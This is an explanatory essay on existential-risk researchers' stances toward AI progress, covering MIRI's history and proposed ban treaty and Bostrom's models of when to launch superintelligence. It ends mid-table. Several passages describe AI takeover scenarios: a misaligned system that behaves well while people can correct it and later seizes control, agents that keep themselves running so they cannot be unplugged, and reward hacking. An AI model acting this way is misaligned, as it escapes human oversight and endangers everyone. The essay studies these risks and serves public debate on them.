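# How existential-risk researchers relate to progress in AI capabilities

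## Who existential-risk researchers are and what they disagree about

Existential-risk researchers study and try to reduce threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), and many researchers now put AI first. Many hope that somebody will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but fear that it will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. They disagree about how to respond. Some campaign to slow AI development or prohibit parts of it, while others take jobs at the companies developing it.

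The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Researchers often shorten this to a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, describe a category that Bostrom called "crunches", in which people survive but never develop into the more capable beings they might have become. A world that stayed safe by permanently giving up advanced technology could fall into that category, so this definition gives a reason to want AI progress as well as a reason to fear it.

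### The people and their institutions

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three overlapping waves. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, shaped it in the early 2000s. Effective altruists brought money and recruits after 2009. More recently, researchers have come from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They tend to care more about how fragile present-day societies are than about distant utopias.

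Some universities set up institutes to study existential risk. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. Cambridge has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016.

Much of the early thinking about AI happened outside universities, in the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately and gather on the web forum LessWrong. The community's best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern research on making AI act according to human values to Yudkowsky's work.

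Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its members judge problems by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Beard and Torres explain that AI can therefore rank above a more probable disaster that plenty of people already work on. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who give great weight to the far future because they expect most of the people who will ever live to live in the future. The movement's donors fund much of the field. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

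Most nonprofits in the field depend on donors of this kind. Redwood Research and Apollo Research do technical safety work, and METR tests the most advanced AI models. The companies that build those models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also employ safety researchers. People move between these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and later became head of safety at a US government centre. METR's staff includes people from AI companies and from effective altruist funders. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a researcher who assesses a company's model may well have close friends who work there.

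According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, these circles have merged into a single community with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. That account is convincing for forums, careers and funding, but less so for strategy. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Some thought the movement had blundered by supporting the leading AI companies, and others thought it had blundered by calling for a pause, meaning a halt to some kind of AI development for a fixed time or until a condition is met.

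Most machine-learning researchers belong to none of these circles, and for years many viewed them with suspicion. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". The two groups also share their work differently. Peer-reviewed conferences still matter to academic careers, while safety researchers often post their findings first on LessWrong, where they get replies within days, mostly from people they know. Their vocabulary differs too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival.

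The distance between existential-risk research and mainstream machine learning has shrunk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A machine-learning researcher can work on reward hacking without having any opinion about extinction, and safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments.

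AI ethics is a separate community, which *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces to work on algorithmic bias, fairness and the social study of science. Its members also tend to favour regulation, but many have regarded AGI as a fiction that distracts from the harm AI does now, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete's introduction to interviews from late 2025 with people who work on AI safety.

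### The vocabulary

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research is meant to let them do more. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Existential-risk researchers worry most about systems that are highly capable but badly aligned.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence depends on the definitions used. McLean asked about "human-level AI", able to do roughly all economically valuable thinking work more cheaply than a human. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, regardless of its other abilities. A researcher could consistently give quite different dates for the two. A person's timelines are their estimate of when AGI or superintelligence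 will arrive, and someone with short timelines expects it within a few years.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figures that Field cites range from 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, for the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. These figures are less comparable than they look, because people differ on whether they mean "by 2100" or "ever" and on whether they assume that somebody builds AGI. "Doom" may mean extinction or a future in which people live on with no say over what happens. The estimate also depends on what a person expects governments and companies to do, so somebody who is confident that the world will stop AI development in time can report a low p(doom) and still campaign for stopping it.

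### Five judgements behind a stance

A researcher's stance on AI progress combines five judgements: how good AGI would be if it went well, and whether a good future needs it; how likely a catastrophe is; when AGI will come; what delay would achieve; and what difference the researcher's own participation makes. Researchers can disagree about any one of these while agreeing on the others.

Some researchers judge the value of AGI by how many minds the future could hold. Beard and Torres recount Bostrom's estimate that our local supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ biological people per century, or about 10³⁸ simulated minds if our descendants turned whole planets into computers. Anyone who thinks this way has a strong reason to want the technology that could bring about such a future, and to avoid mishandling it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), critics from within the field, call this outlook the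 "Techno-Utopian Approach" in *Democratising Risk* and argue that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. A researcher who agrees with them may think AGI would be useful but unnecessary, in which case even a small risk from building it is hard to justify.

How likely a catastrophe seems depends on how one imagines it happening. In the scenario McLean heard most often, somebody builds a capable system whose goals differ from its operators'. The system may behave well while people can still correct it, but it later takes control. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted this scenario to some degree and two rejected it. Others worried about slower damage, such as extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions, or a gradual loss of human influence with no single moment of takeover. The remedies also depend on the scenario. Better alignment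 would help against a system with the wrong goals, but it would do little to stop a government from using an obedient system to seize permanent power.

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect how urgent the work seems and which remedies are feasible. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. A person who expects AGI in three years cannot count on a new treaty or a new generation of doctoral students. But people can be concerned without expecting AGI soon. Russell told Obsolete that the case "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even the possibility of AGI within 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on the problem.

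Delay helps only if people use the time, perhaps for alignment research to catch up with capabilities or for governments to agree on rules. Some researchers favour differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Sceptics reply that a delay would restrain only careful developers. They also warn of an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that could let AI advance suddenly when a pause ends.

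This disagreement rests on an older one about whether anyone can stop a technology at all. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Beard and Torres report that later researchers asked why people could not simply decline to build something they expected to kill them. If Bostrom is right, a delay can change the order in which technologies arrive and how carefully people develop them, but it cannot prevent them from arriving.

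People also disagree about what their own participation changes. A safety researcher inside an AI company may get access to models that outsiders cannot study, and may influence how the company trains and releases them. The same researcher also lends the company a reputation for care and may help it move faster. Research inside companies is also constrained. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large staff of policy, communications and legal reviewers discouraged people from starting some projects. The effect of taking a job also depends on who would otherwise have it, and someone who takes a post that an equally careful colleague would have filled changes very little. Not everyone decides on these grounds. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described company researchers who admitted grave risks but kept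 building, some out of hope for humanity, some because they thought the technology was inevitable, and some to secure their own future.

### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose that Marta and Tom each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if development continues at its present speed. They expect AGI at the same time, and they agree that it would be very good if it went well. Marta campaigns for a pause because she thinks ten more years of safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Tom joins an AI company because he thinks only careful companies would obey a pause, so a careless one would get to AGI first, and he puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 30%.

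Marta and Tom disagree mostly about *q*, the chance that a pause would bind everybody. If both accept Marta's 10% for a pause that holds and Tom's 30% for one that leaks, the risk under a pause is 10*q* + 30(1 − *q*) per cent, which is lower than 20% only when *q* is above one half. Marta believes *q* is close to 1 and Tom believes it is close to 0, and each reasons correctly from that belief. They have agreed about p(doom) from the start, and this has not helped them resolve the disagreement. An inspection system that could catch cheats might help, because it would give Tom a reason to raise his estimate of *q*.

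Even if a pause would backfire, it does not follow that Tom does any good inside a company. He also has to believe that he will do more to make the company careful than to speed it up. If he doubts that, he can oppose a pause from a nonprofit or a ministry. Marta accepts the remaining 10% because she wants what AGI would bring, and she assumes that a good future needs it. If she gave up that assumption, she would have no reason to stop at ten years, and she would ask for a ban.

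### "Doomer" and "accelerationist"

Public debate reduces these disagreements to two labels. A "doomer" thinks that AI may well destroy humanity. An "accelerationist" wants AI to advance faster and worries that regulation will stifle it. Field considers both labels tribal name-calling, and Obsolete notes that many so-called doomers prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. Sun told Qureshi that in Silicon Valley "doomer" has become an insult for people supposedly opposed to progress, the sort who would have rejected the Industrial Revolution. She thinks the insult steers impressionable young people away from careful work.

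The label "doomer" conveys how dangerous a person thinks AI is, but not what they hope for. It covers both people who want to prohibit superintelligence and people who only want to control the speed of its development, without necessarily stopping it. It also suggests a belief that the end is near, which Russell and others say they do not hold.

The term "accelerationist" describes how fast someone wants AI to progress, but not why. An accelerationist may think the danger is negligible, or may think it is serious but fear a rival developer more. Sun also met a few influential people in AI who did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge, a view that removes the usual motive for caution.

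Accelerationists would call Tom a doomer for thinking there is a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, and some of Marta's fellow campaigners would call him an accelerationist for going to work at an AI company.

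## How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went from hastening AI to seeking a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence, but its founders set it up in 2000 to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and still shapes its views, has written frankly about both positions, and his writings show which of his judgements changed.

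### The first aim

In *Sites*, a message announcing two new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. Yudkowsky (1999) explained how to do this in *The Plan to Singularity*. Programmers would write a "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and each redesign would make it better at the next. Volunteers and a new software industry would supply most of the labour, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would raise money. He wanted the seed AI finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

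Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could prevent this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", he wrote. Much like the later case for differential technological development, this argument is about the order in which technologies arrive, but Yudkowsky counted AI among the protective technologies. He expected opposition, and told supporters to be ready to fight AI regulation or, if it passed, to evade it. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

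Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to hasten AI because they assumed that greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had an argument for building superintelligence, which he later took apart in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In 1997 he had reasoned that life either has a meaning or does not. If it does not, every outcome has a utility of zero. Writing *m* for the probability that life has a meaning, the expected value of building superintelligence is then

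*m* × (value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *m*) × 0.

The second term is zero, so he felt entitled to act as though life had a meaning. He thought humans had failed to discover that meaning and would need a superintelligence to tell them. If somebody objected that the superintelligence might exterminate humanity, he answered that it would do so only if that were the right thing to do.

The older Yudkowsky points out that the cancelling trick would work equally well if every outcome had a utility of 100, because a choice depends on differences between outcomes. The worse mistake is in the first term, where the younger Yudkowsky assumed a superintelligence would care about what was right once it discovered it. He thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that understands it, but a machine could understand human morality perfectly well and be indifferent to it.

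He came to see a mind as a physical process that steers the future towards a narrow range of outcomes. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, later illustrated the idea with an imaginary time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and resets time if it has not. The machine does no thinking, yet anyone living in the one history that isn't reset would see the universe fill with paperclips despite every obstacle. Soares used the example to show that a process can be powerful without being conscious, and it also shows that a powerful process need not have a goal worth pursuing.

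The change of mind took several years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a design for a benevolent AI and analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. Yudkowsky later said he had still seen this work as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to have no meaning for an AI to discover. In about 2003, the institute made alignment its main subject. Yudkowsky feared extinction as much as before, but he now counted AI among its possible causes.

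In the 1990s he excused his vague ideas about intelligence and morality on the grounds that lives were at stake and nanotechnology was coming. He now thinks no emergency can excuse such vagueness: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." MIRI applies the same rule to everyone else when it argues for a ban.

### From Friendly AI to despair

At first the institute still meant to build the AI itself. It had dropped the idea of an open-source project in favour of a private research team, and Yudkowsky's work on friendliness gave such a team a goal. Its stated purpose then became more defensive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say the institute aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence.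 Between about 2006 and 2012 it mostly built communities of people who might help, including the rationalist community.

In 2013 MIRI turned to what it calls agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. Its researchers asked, for example, how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved, and how it should model a world that it is part of. They hoped that people who understood these things could design a mind with predictable goals. In 2017 the institute moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

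Despair followed, much of it in public. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. A mock strategy announcement in 2022, "Death with Dignity", struck many readers as resignation. His more serious *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, also from 2022, argued that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure and learn from it, as engineers usually do. MIRI also thought most other alignment researchers were working on problems that had little to do with the core difficulty.

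### The turn to policy

Until 2023, MIRI thought a worldwide halt would be so hard to achieve that it put more hope in somebody aligning an early AGI and using it to stop others from building dangerous ones. MIRI gives two reasons for changing course. First, its hopes for alignment research had sunk further, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Second, politicians and the public had listened to warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum on AI attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

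An article's popularity and a senator's question are weak evidence that governments will stop a major industry, and MIRI did not claim otherwise. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", Bourgon wrote, adding that every other plan seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the top priority. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

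Within the institute, Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update, writing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. She expected to achieve more by giving government scientists and AI companies solid technical evidence than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of MIRI's announcement predicted that it would win little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

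### The book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humans will go extinct if anybody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI.

The argument begins with how developers make modern AI. They use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing the rules that govern its behaviour. Nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one in. Training for long, difficult tasks produces systems that pursue goals, but not necessarily the ones developers intended. A superintelligence with some other goal might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them from building a competitor, or incidentally, by using up what they need to live.

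The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants to curb the race to superintelligence, found the book well argued and highly readable (Haggstrom, in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*). The steps in its argument are not equally well supported. Developers cannot inspect or specify a model's goals with any precision, and models misbehave in ways that their developers tried to prevent. But to conclude that extinction is nearly certain, the book must also show that the remaining errors would be fatal and that nobody could correct them in time.

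### What the draft treaty would do

According to MIRI, the book's website carried a draft treaty at publication. A longer version followed in November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means, and not to permit work that materially advances towards it.

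Most of the treaty's limits concern training runs, the computations that produce new models. It would prohibit any run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

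The treaty would also restrict some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring training runs of that size. A single invention can also equal about two years of this progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

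The halt would have no fixed length and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years could substantially reduce the risk, but they are not confident it would be enough. They suggest these conditions for ending the halt: an alignment field that has been solving relevant problems for years, a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Governments might add their own conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

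Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is more clearly dangerous, which many people who share some of these fears would prefer. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, they say, so a government that waits for the danger to show may act too late. Waiting also makes the treaty harder to enforce, because chips spread and states may build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it, which is far more intrusive than controlling the few organisations able to train it. If the model can do AI research, it may also find algorithms that make the limits on computation useless.

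### Objections and replies

Some readers think MIRI is far too sure that alignment will fail. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein's theory made the search unnecessary. Alignment might look just as hopeless until somebody finds the right concepts. Another commenter worried that any apparent progress on alignment would destroy MIRI's credibility. A defender replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it proves wrong. The defender conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't think alignment would come too late.

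MIRI's history lends the critics some support, because Yudkowsky was once just as sure of the opposite policy, and the nanotechnological war he wanted to forestall by 2010 never happened. He could answer that a government can lift an unnecessary halt, whereas nobody can undo the release of a hostile superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and point out that nuclear regulators act on far smaller risks of far smaller disasters. This is a better argument for doing something than for a halt of several decades. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks five years of research would remove most of it, has good reason to support a pause but little reason to extend it for decades. The longer halt makes sense only to people who share MIRI's pessimism about alignment research.

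The same disagreement arises over automating alignment research. AI companies hope that early AGIs will do much of the work, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones would be dangerous to rely on.

Other critics say that countries would cheat. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, published a separate reply, which argues that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips from a highly concentrated supply chain, and that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Inspectors could track the chips and interview the researchers, and the United States and China could spy on each other. Penalties would begin with sanctions and could escalate to action to disrupt a rogue project. Tom, who opposed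 a pause because he thought only careful companies would obey it, was waiting for something like this inspection system.

The treaty has a serious weakness, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It would leave the world's existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI. A government that openly abandoned the treaty could therefore start a large training run quickly, whereas one that had to rebuild the industry from nothing might need a decade or more. Inspections also depend on advanced AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computation. Scher and colleagues think the plan would work if governments adopted it soon, but they do not promise that it would last.

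An authoritarian government could also use chip tracking and surveillance of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This is less reassuring to someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since they would see the surveillance as a certain harm and rule by a tiny group as speculation.

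### The campaign in 2026

MIRI entered 2026 with more money than it had expected. Its 2025 fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, but an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). In May, MIRI (2026) repeated its case for prohibition in slightly milder terms than the book's title, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with current methods. By June, it had started a news channel and its governance team had six new papers ready to present, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

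MIRI's recent work focuses on the weakest points of the treaty plan. In a memo updated in October 2026, it collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. That is encouraging, but a government willing to discuss governance may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. In another memo, MIRI disputes the idea that a company or government could simply unplug a rogue AI agent, since agents may soon be able to keep themselves running without human help. If so, the off switch that MIRI proposed in 2024 would have to be working before such agents exist. As of early December 2026, MIRI was still seeking an international prohibition, and it saw an opportunity in the calls for a slowdown from AI companies' chief executives and more than a thousand of their employees.

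### Whether a ban fits with wanting superintelligence

MIRI does not want the prohibition to be permanent. In its strategy update, it says that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and refers readers to a 2022 essay, "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". Rob Bensinger compiled the essay from a draft by Soares and conversations between the two.

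Soares expects misaligned superintelligence to turn the reachable universe into a valueless wasteland. With aligned superintelligence, he thinks people could explore the galaxies alongside new kinds of minds and get far better answers about what the future should be like. If humanity could never build superintelligence, he gives odds of four to one that aliens, or an AI they had built, would eventually overpower us, although the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. He describes such figures as rough guesses. Without aliens, he thinks unaided humans would probably manage quite well, especially if groups could always leave to found new societies, but he expects that future to be orders of magnitude worse than one with aligned superintelligence.

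Someone can believe all this and still want a halt. Suppose a future with aligned superintelligence is worth 1,000, a future in which the halt never ends is worth 1, and a future with misaligned superintelligence is worth 0. If racing ahead has a 5% chance of producing an aligned system, it is worth 50 on average. A halt is then better if it has about a 5% chance of ending in aligned superintelligence and otherwise continues. Someone who gives racing a 60% chance of success would need to give the halt about a 60% chance of ending well to prefer it. Soares himself wrote in the essay that it is sane to delay AGI until people have worked out alignment.

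The essay is harder to reconcile with a halt that nobody can end. MIRI admits that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to go ahead. The treaty calls for a consensus among experts, who have disagreed about alignment for as long as the field has existed. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people should attempt alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The treaty's suggested conditions for ending the halt do not include human enhancement. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that enhancement would arrive in time, and one feared that even a kind person, sped up to live through millions of subjective years, might destroy the world by accident.

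In 2022, Soares knew of no better way to stop the spread of AGI than by using one of the first AGIs. He now wants governments to stop it before any AGI exists.

The essay measures success in galaxies and over millions of years, and on that scale a halt of several decades makes almost no difference. It could greatly harm people alive today, if aligned superintelligence would have cured the diseases that kill them in the meantime. Bostrom's reply to the book begins with the point that all of these people will die if nobody builds superintelligence.

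## Nick Bostrom's calculations of when to build superintelligence

In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that delaying space settlement by ten million years would be worthwhile if it made humanity one percentage point more likely to survive. In 2026 he calculated that the best delay before launching superintelligence is often shorter than ten years. The answers differ mainly because the 2026 calculation counted only people who are already alive, while the 2003 argument also counted people who could live in the future.

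The 2003 argument is based on an impersonal view, which counts the value of possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. The 2026 calculations are based on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose.

### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom used existing estimates that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. On those figures, the stars could run about 10³⁸ simulated minds. If each century of delay loses that many potential lives, each second loses roughly 10²⁹. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt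 that a computer could run a mind. It assumes ten billion biological people living around each star, and each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed, although these numbers seem to favor haste. Suppose a settled supercluster would last *T* years and produce the same value, *v*, each year. A delay of *D* years loses at most *vD*, while raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point gains 0.01*vT*. A delay that raises the chance by that much is therefore worthwhile whenever *D* is less than 0.01*T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only one billion, a one-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of 10 million years. Nobody can delay technology for nearly that long, so in practice reducing the risk always takes priority. Bostrom told utilitarians who take the impersonal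 view to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument depends on valuing distant centuries about as much as our own. Bostrom thought it could hold even with some discounting of the future, but it can hold only with a little. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which economists often use, a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify a delay of only about four months.

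According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite Bostrom's title now usually mean the value that extinction would destroy, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

### Differential technological development

If safety matters so much more than speed, people need to decide which technologies to slow. Bostrom proposed a principle for this, differential technological development, in his 2002 paper on existential risks and restated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that people should slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the existential risks from nature or other technologies. The principle is consistent with his technological completion conjecture, under which people still have some choice over the order of inventions.

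The principle does not necessarily count against developing superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help make superintelligence safe. In the book, Bostrom saw this as a reason to want superintelligence first, much as Yudkowsky had in 1999.

*Superintelligence* also distinguishes two kinds of danger that respond differently to delay. A "state risk", such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it. A "step risk" comes from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare. In his 2026 model, Bostrom weighs the step risk of launching superintelligence against the state risk, faced by everybody, of dying of something else first.

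### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares by pointing out that about 170,000 people already die every day. He objects to comparing building AGI to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people will keep dying if no one builds AGI.

Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these risks accumulate. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon. Whether to wait depends on how fast surgeons are improving, how quickly the disease is progressing and how much the patient would enjoy the extra years.

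The comparison with surgery works only on a person-affecting view. A patient who dies in surgery leaves behind a family and a society, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves those generations out. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, including aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds.

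### The 97% threshold

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

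Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) · 1400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%.

The general version uses four more quantities. Let *m*₀ be the chance that a person dies in a given year before AGI, and *m*₁ the same chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, a person can expect 1/*m* more years, which are worth *q*/*m* once quality is included. Launching is better if (1 − *x*) · *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, or

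*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The threshold is high because 1,400 years is 35 times 40 years. If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and gave people only 20 extra years, launching would increase life expectancy only if *x* were below 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present life, the limit would rise to 67%. The 97% figure therefore mostly reflects an assumption about what medicine could do and is little evidence about AI. Someone who thinks ageing would be hard to stop even for a superintelligence should start from a much lower number.

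### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes the option of delaying launch while researchers make AI safer, since people can do something other than launch now or never. Its inputs are the risk of catastrophe if AGI were launched today, the rate at which research reduces that risk, and the death rates before and after AGI.

The best moment to launch comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting one more year. Let *P* be the current risk and *r* the rate at which it falls. (For a yearly reduction of 10%, *r* is about 0.105.) By waiting, people gain a year of ordinary life, and the fall in risk adds about *rP*/*m*₁ years to their life expectancy. But a fraction *m*₀ of them die during the year, and each of those loses an expected (1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years. The gains and losses are equal when

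*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it reaches it. With *m*₀ at 1/40, *m*₁ at 1/1400 and safety improving by 10% a year, the level is about 19%. Somebody who puts today's risk at 20% should wait eight months, and somebody who puts it at 50% should wait more than nine years. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for other starting points:

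| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
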